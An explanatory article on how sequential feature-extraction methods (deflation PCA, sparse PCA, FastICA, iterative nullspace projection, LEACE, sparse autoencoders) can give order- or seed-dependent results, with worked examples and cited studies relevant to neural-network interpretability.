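# Order dependence in methods that extract neural network features one at a time

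## What does it mean to extract features one at a time?

Extracting features from a neural network means trying to break its internal state into parts, called features, that each represent something, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person it mentions. Several common methods extract features one at a time by finding the best one, removing it from the data, and searching what remains for the next. Statisticians call the removal step deflation.

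Sequential extraction is simple, but it can be order dependent, meaning that extracting a different feature first may change the features extracted later. Methods that learn all the features at once avoid this problem but have a similar one, because two runs from different random starting points can end with different sets of features. Both problems matter for claims that a network contains or lacks a feature for something like deception, since such claims should not depend on an arbitrary choice in the method.

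### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation and written x here, for each position in the input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word). A direction is a vector u of length one in the same space. Researchers can measure how far x extends along u by taking the dot product x·u, and they can edit x by adding a multiple of u, which moves it along that direction.

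A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that researchers take the network to represent. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that some geometric structure in activation space predict the concept and be causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Researchers usually work on the assumption that this structure is a single direction. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α gives the strength of one feature on that input. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

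A further hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of d dimensions, so under superposition some feature directions must overlap, which causes problems for extracting features one at a time. Nobody has established that large language models use superposition.

### Probes and dictionaries

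Researchers who already know which property they want to find can train a linear probe. They collect activations, label each one (as coming from a true or false statement, for instance), and fit a linear classifier. The classifier consists of a vector w and a threshold, chosen so that for an activation x, w·x tends to be above the threshold for one label and below it for the other. Scaling w to length one gives a direction. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies used probes to test whether a layer's activations encoded syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the information linearly, but not that the network uses it.

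Without labels, researchers can instead learn a dictionary, a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, are directions. Each activation x gets a sparse code z, a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero, such that x ≈ Dz. A few atoms are therefore enough to approximate any one activation, though the dictionary may contain several times d atoms.

The standard tool for this is now the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder computes the code in one pass, z = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder multiplies the code by D. In the basic version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average of

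‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, with λ setting the balance between them. One entry of the code, together with its atom, is a latent. The neutral word is useful because a latent may or may not correspond to a feature.

### The common template

Sequential methods differ a good deal in purpose, but they share a loop. Let R₀ be the original data. In round t, the method

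1. finds the direction d_t that maximises some score on what remains, R_{t−1};
2. records d_t;
3. removes d_t's contribution, which gives R_t;
4. goes back to the search, until the score is too low or the rounds run out.

Principal component analysis (PCA) by deflation, as described in *Fast Deflation Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Subspace Projections* (Xu, Yang and Zhang, 2019), scores each direction by the variance of the data along it, then projects the winning direction out of the covariance matrix. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), trains a linear probe for a chosen concept, then projects the probe's direction out of every activation before training the next probe. Matching pursuit, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds into a sparse autoencoder (SAE), keeps the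 dictionary fixed during the search. It scores each atom by its dot product with what remains of one activation, then subtracts the winning atom's contribution.

Unlike PCA and INLP, which run over a whole dataset and return directions, matching pursuit runs separately on each activation and returns a code. An unlucky early choice in matching pursuit therefore harms the description of only one input, whereas in PCA or INLP it affects everything downstream.

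All of these loops are greedy, meaning that no later round revises an earlier choice, so mistakes carry forward. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), a paper on statistics for spatial data, makes the general point that the accuracy of later components depends on how errors in the earlier directions alter the residual (what is left after removal). How the removal is done can also matter. According to *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (2020), all deflation methods give the same solutions in standard PCA but not in sparse PCA, a variant whose components may use only a few of the original variables.

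Although features are normally selected by score, the order of extraction can change in at least two ways. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, a slightly different sample of activations may reverse their order. A researcher may also choose the order by hand, for example by removing one concept before another.

### Two projections in two orders

The removal step alone can create order dependence, as a two-dimensional example shows. The activation is x = (1, 1), and the directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.866) lie 60 degrees apart. Projecting u out of x means subtracting the part of x that lies along u, which leaves x − (x·u)u.

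| What comes out | After one step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| u, then v | (0, 1) | (−0.433, 0.25) |
| v, then u | (0.317, −0.183) | (0, −0.183) |
| u and v jointly | – | (0, 0) |

In the top row, x·u is 1, so removing u leaves (0, 1). The dot product of that vector with v is 0.866, so subtracting 0.866v, which is (0.433, 0.75), leaves (−0.433, 0.25). In the middle row, x·v is 1.366, and removing v leaves (0.317, −0.183). Removing u then sets the horizontal coordinate to 0, leaving (0, −0.183). The two final vectors point in different directions and have lengths of 0.5 and 0.183.

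Neither leftover is zero, even though u and v together span the whole plane. When u is removed first, removing v puts some of u back. Since v has a horizontal part, subtracting a multiple of it shifts the horizontal coordinate that the earlier step had set to zero. The resulting vector, (−0.433, 0.25), is perpendicular to v but has a component of −0.433 along u. Each repetition of the two removals cuts the leftover to a quarter of its length, so no finite number of repetitions brings it to zero.

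Joint removal avoids this by taking out the whole span of u and v (all their linear combinations) at once. Equivalently, one can replace v with the part of it perpendicular to u, rescaled to length one, which here is (0, 1). Removing u and (0, 1) in either order leaves zero.

The general rule follows from a line of algebra. Write P_u = I − uuᵀ for the operation that projects out u, and P_v likewise. Then

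P_vP_u − P_uP_v = (u·v)(vuᵀ − uvᵀ).

The factor u·v is zero when the directions are perpendicular, and the bracket is zero when they are parallel. At any other angle the two operations do not commute, so their order changes the result for some activations. The gap between the two results equals |cos θ| sin θ times the length of the part of x that lies in the plane of the two directions, where θ is the angle between them. This multiplier is 0.433 at 60 degrees and peaks at 0.5 at 45 degrees. For two nearly perpendicular directions with a cosine of 0.05, swapping the order changes the result by about 5 percent of that length. So if superposition packs features into nearly perpendicular directions, a single swap changes the result only slightly, though small gaps could accumulate over hundreds of removals.

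The same rule extends from single directions to whole subspaces. Pankov (2019), in *Commutativity preserving transformations on conjugacy classes of finite rank self-adjoint operators*, states that two orthogonal projections commute if and only if one set of perpendicular axes includes axes that span each subspace. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (2026) expresses this condition as a requirement that the cosine of each principal angle between the subspaces be zero or one. The product of the projections is then the projection onto the subspaces' intersection.

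Non-commuting projections make an order effect possible, but not necessarily large. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) used a sequence of projections to remove demographic information such as gender from the representations of multilingual language models. They tried removing the directions common to all languages before the language-specific ones, and then tried the reverse order. Both orders reduced bias about equally well, and they suggest that the main bias directions are stable enough to be removed in either order. Their main results cover only one order, so it is hard to tell how closely the two matched.

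Order can affect which directions a method finds, even when the projections that remove them commute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain training conditions, successive INLP directions are perpendicular, so the projections commute and the problem in the table does not arise. But each probe is still trained on what the earlier probes left behind, so a different first probe could lead to different later ones.

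### Order, random starts and ambiguous data

If two researchers extract different features from the same activations, order dependence is one possible cause. It can occur without any randomness. Every step in the example above is deterministic, so repeating the steps in the same order gives the same numbers.

Another problem is seed sensitivity. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training usually begins, and two seeds can lead to different solutions. This is the relevant problem for an ordinary SAE, which has no order of extraction to vary because every training step adjusts all its latents together to reduce a single loss. Its runs differ by initialization, and may also differ in the order of training examples, which is not an order of extraction. The differences can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo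 and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the features in an SAE with 131,000 latents were common to different seeds. Some newer designs reintroduce a sequence. For example, the SAE that Costa and colleagues propose selects latents one by one for each input, whereas the usual encoder selects them all at once.

The remaining cause, non-identifiability, lies in the problem rather than the algorithm. Several answers fit the data and the stated assumptions equally well, so even a perfect optimiser cannot determine which one is correct. For example, a linear autoencoder, which is an SAE without the sparsity, reconstructs the data as DZ, where D is the dictionary and Z contains the codes. For any invertible matrix A, the dictionary DA with the codes A⁻¹Z gives the same reconstruction and therefore the same loss.

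People use "identifiability" to mean two things for SAEs. Barez and colleagues use it to mean recovering the true dictionary, if one exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes this from agreement between runs and treats agreement as a prerequisite, because two runs that disagree badly cannot both have found the true dictionary. Agreement does not guarantee recovery, since a method with no randomness will repeat the same errors on every run.

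The linear autoencoder also shows why it makes sense to study extraction order and random starts together. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, describe a result from 2014. The ordinary loss recovers the subspace that PCA would find, but not the individual components. Suppose the loss instead requires the first atom to reconstruct the data as well as it can alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on, with all atoms perpendicular. Training then recovers the individual PCA components in order of variance, provided that no two variances are equal. So PCA's components are unique partly because they are ordered. Without that order, the same data allow many solutions, and the random start determines which one a training run returns.

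### Which differences matter

Some differences between runs don't matter. If latent 17 in one run has the same atom as latent 4,302 in another, only the numbering differs. Sign flips are also harmless in PCA, since reversing both a direction and its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Signs need more care in SAEs because most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so an atom and its opposite are separate latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such opposing pairs.

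A fair comparison of two dictionaries has to ignore how their atoms are numbered. Wang and colleagues therefore pair the atoms in whichever way gives the highest total cosine similarity, then average the similarity over the pairs. An average of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from numbering, while an average well below 1 means that the directions themselves differ.

Two runs that disagree in this way can still find directions that span the same subspace. In the worked example, any two non-parallel directions in the plane could replace u and v, and removing them jointly would still leave zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with SAEs on synthetic data, where training could recover a low-dimensional subspace even though the individual latents within it changed from seed to seed. Erasing the whole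 subspace gives the same result with either run, but someone who builds a monitor on a single latent may find that its counterpart in the other run responds to different inputs.

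## When does deflation give the same components every time?

Deflation works best for ordinary PCA, where it returns the same components every time, apart from their signs, if arithmetic is exact and no two components have the same variance. Sparse PCA and independent component analysis also extract and remove one component at a time, but they lack the property that guarantees this consistency, so their results can depend on the removal rule, the extraction order or the starting point.

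### Why exact PCA has one answer

PCA works on the covariance matrix C of the activations, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance along a direction u is uᵀCu. The direction that maximises this variance is an eigenvector of C, meaning that multiplying it by C only rescales it, so Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance along u.

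The usual removal step, Hotelling's deflation, subtracts that variance from the matrix:

C′ = C − (uᵀCu)uuᵀ.

Mackey (2008), in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, proves in two lines that this works. Multiplying u by C′ gives λu − λu = 0, so no variance remains along u. Any other eigenvector w is perpendicular to u, so the subtracted term maps it to zero and C′w = Cw. The other components therefore keep their directions and variances, and the one with the second-largest variance is extracted next.

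Exact PCA gives the same set of components whatever order they are removed in. For example, two variables with variance 2 each and covariance 1 have the covariance matrix C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its eigenvectors are (0.707, 0.707), with eigenvalue 3, and (0.707, −0.707), with eigenvalue 1. Removing the component with eigenvalue 3 leaves [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], in which (0.707, −0.707) still has eigenvalue 1. If the component with eigenvalue 1 were removed first, (0.707, 0.707) would still have eigenvalue 3.

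### Ties and near-ties

The components are unique only if the eigenvalues differ. *Group-sparse block PCA and explained variance* (Chavent and Chavent, 2017) states this condition using the singular values of the data matrix, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues. If the singular values are strictly decreasing, the solution is unique, except that each component can be multiplied by −1.

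Suppose that two perpendicular eigenvectors u and w share the eigenvalue λ. Any direction cos θ·u + sin θ·w then has variance λ(cos²θ + sin²θ) = λ, so these directions form a circle of equally good answers. The leading eigenvector is commonly found by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by C and rescales it. If λ is the largest eigenvalue, power iteration converges to the point on the circle closest to the random start. The next round then returns the perpendicular direction in the same plane. Two runs with different seeds would therefore find different axes in the same plane.

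Searching for all the components at once can create the same ambiguity even without ties, as it did in the linear autoencoder. Chavent and Chavent note that when the search maximises a weighted sum of the variances along several perpendicular directions, equal weights determine only the leading subspace, and unequal weights are needed to determine the individual components.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are common enough to matter. Two classical theorems, which Liao, Kim and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, describe what happens when a small symmetric matrix H disturbs the covariance matrix. Weyl's inequality guarantees that each eigenvalue moves by at most ‖H‖, the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation of the leading eigenvector:

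sin(angle) ≤ ‖H‖ / gap,

where the gap is the distance from the original top eigenvalue to the nearest of the other eigenvalues after the disturbance. A small gap therefore makes for a weak guarantee about the direction, while the guarantee about the eigenvalues stays as it was.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated variables have variances of 1.01 and 1, and sampling error adds a spurious covariance of 0.01. The eigenvalues become about 1.016 and 0.994, a shift of only 0.006 each, but the leading direction rotates by nearly 32 degrees. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same error would rotate it by about 0.6 degrees. Researchers who draw different samples of activations can therefore find nearly the same total variance in a plane but different axes within it.

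### How an early error reaches later components

Software never finds an eigenvector exactly, so deflation subtracts a slightly wrong direction. Near-ties between eigenvalues also make this worse, because each step of power iteration multiplies the error by roughly the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 10 steps when the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, but about 700 when they are 1.01 and 1.

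Liao and colleagues work out how such errors spread. Let u*_k be the true k-th component, u_k the leading eigenvector of the matrix the algorithm actually uses in round k, and v_k the direction it computes. The difference δ_k = v_k − u_k is the numerical error of that round. Extra iterations in round k shrink δ_k by bringing v_k closer to u_k, but they don't reduce the difference between u_k and u*_k, which comes from errors in earlier rounds.

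Provided that the numerical errors are small enough relative to the smallest gap between eigenvalues, the total error satisfies

‖v_k − u*_k‖ ≤ 5 Σᵢ (λᵢ/λ_k) ‖δᵢ‖ Πⱼ (3 + 2λⱼ/(λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)),

where the sum covers rounds i = 1 to k and the product covers j = i + 1 to k. So an error made in round i picks up another factor for every later round, and that factor is large when an eigenvalue is close to the next one.

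The growth can be fast. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the factors for the second to fifth components are 9, 11, 13 and 15, and their product is 19,305. The eigenvalue ratio and the constant in front together multiply this by 25. An error of one millionth in the first component therefore adds about 0.48 to the bound on the error in the fifth. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so a bound this large guarantees very little.

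This is an upper bound, so errors may usually grow less than it allows. For power iteration, Liao and colleagues prove a tighter bound that grows exponentially with a constant base instead of nearly factorially. They also show that the problem matters in practice. When they used deflation to cluster images of handwritten digits, the clusters matched the true digits better with more power iterations.

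An error in one component affects only the components extracted after it, so the earlier components are more reliable than the later ones. Chavent and Chavent consider the accumulated error harmless when a user wants only a few components. Deflation also lets the user inspect the components already found before deciding whether to extract another, unlike methods that compute a fixed number of components together.

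### Sparse PCA: when the component is not an eigenvector

Ordinary principal components usually mix all the variables, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse PCA limits how many variables each component can use. The best direction under this limit is generally not an eigenvector, so Cu no longer equals λu and the two-line proof fails. Mackey observes that most sparse PCA methods still used Hotelling's deflation without justification.

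The matrix C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] shows what goes wrong. If each component may use only one variable, the candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have variance 2, so the first choice is a tie. Suppose the software picks the first variable, u = (1, 0). Mackey compares Hotelling's rule for removing this component with two alternatives, and each of the three rules leaves a different matrix.

| Deflation rule | New covariance matrix | Result here |
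|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | C − (uᵀCu)uuᵀ | [[0, 1], [1, 2]] |
| Projection | (I − uuᵀ)C(I − uuᵀ) | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] |
| Schur complement | C − CuuᵀC/(uᵀCu) | [[0, 0], [0, 1.5]] |

Hotelling's deflation produces a matrix that cannot be a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues are about 2.41 and −0.41, and the negative one would imply a negative variance. The first variable now has variance 0 but covariance 1 with the second, which is impossible because a variable that never varies cannot covary with anything. Because of this leftover covariance, the leading eigenvector of the new matrix is about (0.38, 0.92), so a later component that could use two variables would include the first variable again, even though deflation was supposed to remove it.

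Projection deflation sets the first variable to zero in every data point and leaves the second unchanged, with variance 2. Schur complement deflation also removes the part of the second variable that a linear regression on the first predicts, which lowers its variance by 1²/2 = 0.5, to 1.5. Both results are correct because they measure different quantities, the second variable's total variance and the variance that remains once the first variable is known. When u is a true eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, all three formulas reduce to C − λuuᵀ, so the choice of rule makes no difference in ordinary PCA.

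With only two variables, every rule eventually selects both, but adding a third can change which components are selected. Suppose the third variable has variance 1.8 and is uncorrelated with the other two, and we stop after two components. Projection deflation selects variables 1 and 2 however we break the initial tie, because the one left after the first step still has variance 2, which is more than 1.8. Schur complement deflation reduces that variance to 1.5, so it selects variable 3 second. It is order dependent in the full sense, because the set of components changes and not just their numbering: it returns variables 1 and 3 if the tie goes to variable 1, and variables 2 and 3 if it goes to variable 2.

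Sparse components need not be perpendicular to one another, so repeated projection deflation can restore part of an earlier direction, as in the two-projection example. Mackey's orthogonalized deflation uses the remedy from that example and removes only the part of each new component that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Schur complement deflation needs no correction because anything it removes stays removed. *Multi-Rank Sparse and Functional PCA* (2019) also finds that, of these three basic rules, only the Schur complement captures each component's signal without reintroducing it later.

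Mackey also proposes a generalized deflation that changes the search as well as the removal. The search scores each candidate only by the variance it explains beyond the components already found.

Mackey compared the rules on two datasets. The first was a standard benchmark of 13 measurements on 180 pit props (timbers used in mines). Two search algorithms, DCPCA and GSLDA, each extracted six components from it, with at most four variables per component. The second dataset recorded the activity of 21 genes in 5,759 cell nuclei from fruit fly embryos, and Mackey extracted eight components from it. The table gives the share of total variance that the components together explained.

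| Deflation rule | Pit props, DCPCA | Pit props, GSLDA | Gene expression, GSLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | 73.4% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Orthogonalized Hotelling | 63.2% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Orthogonalized projection | 77.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| Schur complement | 79.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Generalized | 78.9% | 82.2% | 79.6% |

Within each column, every rule had an equally good first component because deflation had not yet happened, and differences appeared only afterwards. In the DCPCA run, the second component from Schur complement deflation added less variance than those from the other rules, but its third added much more, and its final total was the highest. A rule that looks worse after two rounds can be better after six, which is a general risk with greedy methods.

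Explained variance doesn't show whether a method has found the right components. Chavent and Chavent tested this on synthetic data with four known components. The 20 variables came in five groups of four, and each true component left at least one group unused. Across 100 datasets of 300 samples and another 100 of 3,000, an algorithm that optimised all four components together recovered them better than deflation did. Joint optimisation could still find the components in the wrong order, so Chavent and Chavent started every run from the ordinary PCA solution to reduce that risk.

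### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are mixtures of statistically independent hidden variables, much as microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same voices. The model is x = Ωz, where z contains the independent components and Ω is an unknown mixing matrix. The aim is to find an unmixing matrix that recovers z, up to the order, signs and scales of its entries.

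Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data, transforming it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. PCA cannot rank directions in whitened data because they all have the same variance. ICA instead scores each direction by how far the data along it depart from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Mixing independent variables tends to make the result more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the original components. ICA works with at most one Gaussian component, because rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussians leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

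One common score is the absolute value of the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. A mixture of whitened components with weights u has kurtosis Σ uᵢ⁴κᵢ. The squared weights add up to 1, so no mixture can score higher than the highest-scoring single component. Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues (2015), in *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*, show that if at most one component has zero kurtosis, repeatedly maximising this score finds all the components one by one. Maximising the sum of the scores over all directions at once finds the same set.

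Ties matter less here than in PCA. If two components both have kurtosis 3, an equal mixture of them has a kurtosis of only 1.5, so the score still peaks at the components, and the tie leaves only their order undetermined. This depends on the algorithm, though. An older method called FOBI takes the eigenvectors of a matrix of fourth moments, and when kurtosis values tie, it recovers only the subspace that the tied components span.

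### Why FastICA depends on its starting point

The best-known ICA algorithm is FastICA, and its deflation-based version extracts one component at a time. Muehlmann, Fačevicová and colleagues (2020), in *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data*, set out the procedure. After centring and whitening the data, the algorithm

1. picks a starting direction u;
2. replaces u with E[g(u·x)x] − E[g′(u·x)]u, where E is the average over the data and g is a chosen nonlinear function, such as the cube or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh);
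3. subtracts from u its components along all the directions already found;
4. rescales u to length one, and goes back to step 2 until u stops changing;
5. records u and starts again with a new direction.

Step 3 is the deflation. It leaves the whitened data alone and instead confines each new search to directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Step 2 usually leads to a nearby peak of the score, although in theory the search should always find the highest peak first. Every independent component is a peak. When the algorithm uses the cube and has unlimited data, step 2 changes the weight uᵢ on each component to κᵢuᵢ³ before rescaling. Suppose one component has a Laplace distribution, whose kurtosis is 3, and another has a logistic distribution, whose kurtosis is 1.2. Each pass cubes the ratio of the logistic weight to the Laplace weight and multiplies it by 0.4. If the search starts midway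 between the two, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.4 and then towards zero, so the algorithm finds the Laplace component. If it starts 60 degrees from the Laplace component, the ratio rises from 1.73 to 2.08, then 3.6, and keeps rising, so the algorithm finds the logistic component first, despite its lower score. The boundary between these outcomes is 57.7 degrees from the Laplace component.

If the model held exactly and data were unlimited, changing the extraction order would only renumber the components. The true directions are perpendicular after whitening, so restricting later searches to perpendicular directions would not exclude any of them. With a finite sample, the first direction is estimated with some error, and every later direction must be perpendicular to that estimate. Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2015) note in *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator* that a new extraction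 order therefore changes the estimates by more than a permutation. If the starting point is random, re-expressing the same data in different coordinates can therefore also change the components.

Their formulas give the combined large-sample variance of the two cross-terms in the unmixing matrix for any pair of components (the amounts by which each estimate picks up the other component). This variance is (2α + 1)/n, where n is the sample size and α depends only on the nonlinearity and the distribution of whichever component the algorithm found earlier. A component that is hard to estimate therefore adds the most error when it is found early, and the last component's α does not enter the total over all pairs.

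In *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices*, Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2012) calculated the effect for three components with Laplace, logistic and beta(3,3) distributions (the last is a bounded, symmetric hump). They could make the algorithm find the components in either of two orders by changing only the starting values. The table gives the total variance of the cross-terms, multiplied by the sample size. The last row is the sum of their pairwise values for the best order under each nonlinearity.

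| Order of extraction | tanh | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, logistic, Laplace | 50.74 | 51.66 |
| Laplace, logistic, beta | 31.78 | 57.86 |
| Best order, with logistic last | 24.54 | 32.80 |

With tanh, extracting the beta component first instead of the Laplace component raises the variance by 60 percent, so it takes about 60 percent more data to reach the same accuracy. With the cube, extracting the beta component first is more accurate. But the cube corresponds to the kurtosis score, and the Laplace component has the highest kurtosis, so greedy extraction takes the Laplace component first and gives the less accurate set.

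If the data follow the ICA model, these variances shrink as the sample grows, and eventually all orders agree. But Himberg and Hyvärinen point out in *Icasso* that real data never follow the model exactly, so the score may have many equally good local optima. In that case, more data would not necessarily make different runs agree.

### Repairs

If the order matters, one remedy is to choose the order that minimises the total large-sample variance. The algorithm in *Deflation-based FastICA reloaded* (Nordhausen, Ilmonen and colleagues, 2011) first makes a rough estimate of all the components with another method. It uses this estimate to find the best order, then starts FastICA so as to extract the components in that order. In the example above, it would extract the logistic component last. *Deflation-Based FastICA With Adaptive Choices of Nonlinearities* (Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues,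 2014) extends the idea by choosing a separate nonlinearity for each component.

Fixing the order makes the result repeatable, but it relies on the rough estimate. It can also fail when two components have almost equal scores. In the 2015 simulations by Miettinen and colleagues, the algorithm did not always extract such components in the intended order, and this could greatly affect its accuracy.

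Another remedy is to extract all the components at the same time. Symmetric FastICA updates each direction separately, then adjusts them all together to make them perpendicular, so that no direction has priority. Muehlmann and colleagues compare this adjustment to averaging, in that it spreads errors across the directions instead of passing them from one to the next. With large samples, the starting point usually affects only the order and signs of the components.

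For two components with the same distribution, sharing the error halves the variance of the cross-terms compared with deflation. But when some components are much easier to find than others, sharing can make the good estimates worse by mixing in error from the poor ones. Miettinen and colleagues show that if one of the two components is Gaussian, symmetric FastICA is always less accurate than deflation. They favour a variant, squared symmetric FastICA, which gives more weight to the less Gaussian components during the adjustment. They compared it with deflation on simulated pairs of components, drawing 10,000 samples of 1,000 points for each pair. Deflation's error was 0.72 to 2.27 times the variant's, and it was larger for most pairs. They rank deflation last overall, but they call the ranking crude and stress that no version is best in every case.

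Neither remedy shows whether a particular component would reappear in another run. Icasso, a software package by Himberg and Hyvärinen, tests this by running FastICA many times, pooling the components and grouping similar ones into clusters. A tight cluster indicates that the runs keep finding nearly the same component, while an isolated point indicates a component that depends on the circumstances of its run.

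According to Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, the user can change the random start and keep the data fixed, keep the start and resample the data, or change both. Comparing these settings helps to separate sensitivity to the random start from sampling error. A component whose estimates scatter when only the start changes reflects the algorithm's many local optima. One whose estimates are stable across starts but scatter under resampling probably needs more data. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, and the software can handle only about 1,000 to 2,000 estimates, or roughly 70 to 130 runs at 15 components per run.

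Resampling one dataset cannot show whether a component would appear in new data. Brain researchers, who use ICA heavily, can check this with data from different people or separate recording sessions. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, propose testing whether similar components recur across these datasets. They developed the test because hardly any methods existed for deciding whether an independent component was statistically significant, even though ICA was already widely used.

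## What does iterative nullspace projection measure?

Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove a concept from activations. Other researchers have since counted the rounds until probes could no longer detect the concept, and treated that count as the number of directions a network uses for it. The count is unreliable for this purpose because it depends on the coordinate system, the probe and the stopping rule. It can rise from one to two while the concept and all the information about it stay the same.

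### How the algorithm works

Iterative nullspace projection aims for what Ravfogel and colleagues call linear guarding, which means that after the edit, no linear classifier should predict the concept better than always guessing the most common label. Their main concern was fairness, for instance preventing a classifier from using gender. Each round trains a linear probe and projects its weights w out of every activation. The projected activations lie in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. The rounds continue until no new probe beats the majority guess or a preset limit is reached. With two labels, each round removes one dimension.

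The directions come out perpendicular if the loss is convex and each classifier starts from zero weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent. Each training step then adds a multiple of some projected activation to the weights. All the projected activations lie in the nullspaces of the earlier classifiers, so the new weights do too. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that removing w (scaled to length one) changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their components along w, which limits the damage to other information. They prove nothing about how many rounds the algorithm needs.

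Their first experiment used GloVe, a standard set of English word vectors, with 7,500 words labelled as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral. A linear classifier initially separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, though a small neural network still reached 85 percent, because INLP removes only linear information. In experiments on short biographies, they ran 100 to 300 rounds. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

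The words most aligned with each direction give some reason for doubt. In the biographies, the first direction has "he" and "his" at one end and "she" and "her" at the other. The fifth has "1935", "1955" and "namely" at one end and "Roots", "Issue" and "yoga" at the other.

### Why one probe is not enough

Each probe depends on the earlier ones, so an arbitrary choice in one round affects all later rounds. In the biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on a single profession, chosen at random, because gender may still be predictable from activations within one profession, such as nursing, even when it isn't across the whole dataset. Two runs could therefore remove different directions.

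Even without randomness, one round usually leaves information about the label that the next round can use. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing every activation with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's average loss when the loss is convex. If the class means are equal, these replacements are identical and carry no information about the label.

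Removing one direction, the difference δ between the two class means, is enough to erase a two-valued concept. A trained probe generally points in a different direction. A least-squares probe, for example, points along C⁻¹δ, where C is the covariance matrix, because it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. Projecting out C⁻¹δ removes all of δ only if the two are parallel, which requires δ to be an eigenvector of C. Otherwise part of δ remains, and the next probe can find it.

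With unlimited data and exact least squares, iterative nullspace projection runs for as many rounds as there are distinct eigenvalues among the principal components that make up δ. If δ has even a small part along every component, all the distinct eigenvalues count, which could mean thousands of rounds in a large model. In practice, the procedure ends much sooner, when the remaining signal becomes too weak for the probe to detect.

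### Erasing in one step

Mean projection removes δ directly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues compared it with INLP on the GloVe gender data in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). With two classes, a single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, whereas INLP needed 14 rounds to reach the same level. Mean projection also did less damage, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while INLP changed 43.

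After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that the original vectors contained a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the classifier was already near chance. They then replaced the 35 rounds with one mean projection followed by 34 random ones, and the average correlation was 0.478, close to the INLP result. Many of the 35 rounds therefore probably had little to do with gender.

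LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, also equalises the class means, but with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It whitens the data, projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and reverses the whitening. For two classes with overall mean μ, this amounts to

x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = C⁻¹δ.

Like INLP, LEACE thus uses the probe direction w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, but it subtracts that amount along δ, whereas INLP subtracts it along w.

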